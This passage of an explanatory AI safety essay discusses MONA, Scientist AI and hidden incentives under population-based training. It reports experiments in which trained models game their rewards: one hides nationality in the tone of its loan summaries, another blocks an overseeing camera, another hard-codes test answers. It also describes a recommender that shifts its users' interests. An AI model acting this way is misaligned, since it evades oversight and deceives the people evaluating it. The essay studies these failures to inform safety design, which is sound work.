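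In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only that summary to decide whether to approve the loan. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher as having a low debt ratio and an English teacher with the same finances as having very little disposable income. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality.

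The third experiment used a grid where the agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this. Blocking the camera lets the agent push in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the team's published data that an ordinarily trained network blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases, while one trained with MONA blocked it in none and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

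These results depend on approving steps without considering their outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues instead had a fixed copy of the model finish the task from each loan summary, and based approval on the score of the resulting decision, the hidden signals came back. MONA also can't prevent an exploit that takes only one step, such as writing code that detects the test cases and prints the expected answers.

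Heath replaced the perfect approval in the grid with a learned approximation. The best version never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had at most a few thousand training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. The result therefore shows that learned approval can be hard to learn from, but it is only weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

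MONA's main drawback is that the agent learns only strategies whose value the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a mistake to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. In 2025 they didn't recommend the method for the systems of the time. The drawback is especially serious for a formal criterion, because a theorem prover's strangest steps may be its best, and a sound checker can confirm the finished proof even if nobody approved those steps.

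### Predicting without acting

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system built without goals. It learns to explain data and estimate probabilities under a training objective that doesn't depend on how its answers affect the world. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking it about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence, which is close to the counterfactual oracle.

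*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument more formal. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of statements. A sentence from a website enters this set as a record that a certain person wrote it at a certain time, not as a fact. The Predictor therefore learns to explain human expressions of ambition or fear as evidence, rather than to continue them as a language model does. Training must be "consequence-invariant", which means that nothing that happens after people use a prediction may influence the Predictor's training or the choice of later Predictors.

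They prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding program uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the answer is to cause harm, and withholds it if the risk is too high. To do damage, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose this takes 20 particular errors, and each occurs independently in one starting network in ten. Then one network in 10^20 would make them all, and training does not directly favour that network.

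The invented figures in that example depend heavily on the errors being independent. A single tendency to underrate one kind of danger could produce all 20 errors together. Bengio and colleagues assume that dangerous Predictors are rare and give arguments for this, but they haven't measured it in a trained system. They also specify what the statement-labelling step must achieve but don't supply an algorithm for it. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

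A predictor doesn't carry out tasks, so someone has to decide how to use its answers. Suppose a simple program asks the Predictor how likely each of the sorting agent's plans is to succeed. It answers 0.6 for searching alone and 0.8 for asking for a processor, and gains nothing from either. If the program then carries out the plan with the higher number, it acquires the processor. The combined system therefore has the incentive that the Predictor lacks. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't prevent this, and want any such program to be explicit, open to audit and subject to the check for harm. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise argues that Scientist AI needs independent verification and operational controls, so even this design still needs barriers.

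### A short-sighted learner inside a longer loop

Several of these designs rely on a learner that ignores the later effects of its actions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether such a learner still ignores those effects when something else selects among learners. They distinguish an incentive that is absent from one that is hidden, meaning that it exists but the training method doesn't lead the learner to act on it.

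In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward at each step is as follows.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the present reward by half a point and lowers the next reward by a full point. A learner trained only on its present reward should therefore defect, and almost all did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method of training many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often learned to cooperate, although the reward had not changed.

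The outer loop compares whole learners, so it favours one that always cooperates, which earns 0 per step, over one that always defects, which earns −0.5. This happened even when the outer loop compared rewards from a single step, because an agent that cooperates now has probably also cooperated just before. Q-learning sometimes failed for a similar reason without any outer loop. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, even though it was set to ignore future rewards.

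The same effect appeared in a simulation of a news service that predicts which articles users will click. In the simulation, showing users a topic makes them more interested in it, and satisfied users visit more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its users' interests also changed faster and further.

A company that trains a boxed or MONA agent might compare several versions and keep the one with the best results over a month. That comparison is also an outer loop, and it can select a version that influences its operators even though no version learned to value next month's score. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid using the consequences of predictions to choose later Predictors. This rule is demanding for a business, which would normally replace a product that customers disliked.

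Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step, a remedy they call context swapping. A learner that cooperates then raises the reward of whichever learner arrives next, much as the sorting network that slowed the clock improved the reading for binary insertion. In the simple tests, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly its original level, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and the shortest interval.

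When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the news simulation experiment, context swapping slowed the change in users' interests at first but led to more change in the end. They point out that each learner eventually returns to an environment it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. Scoring the recommenders as if they had not influenced users' interests reduced the change, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Interests still drifted, as they did even when the recommender chose articles at random.
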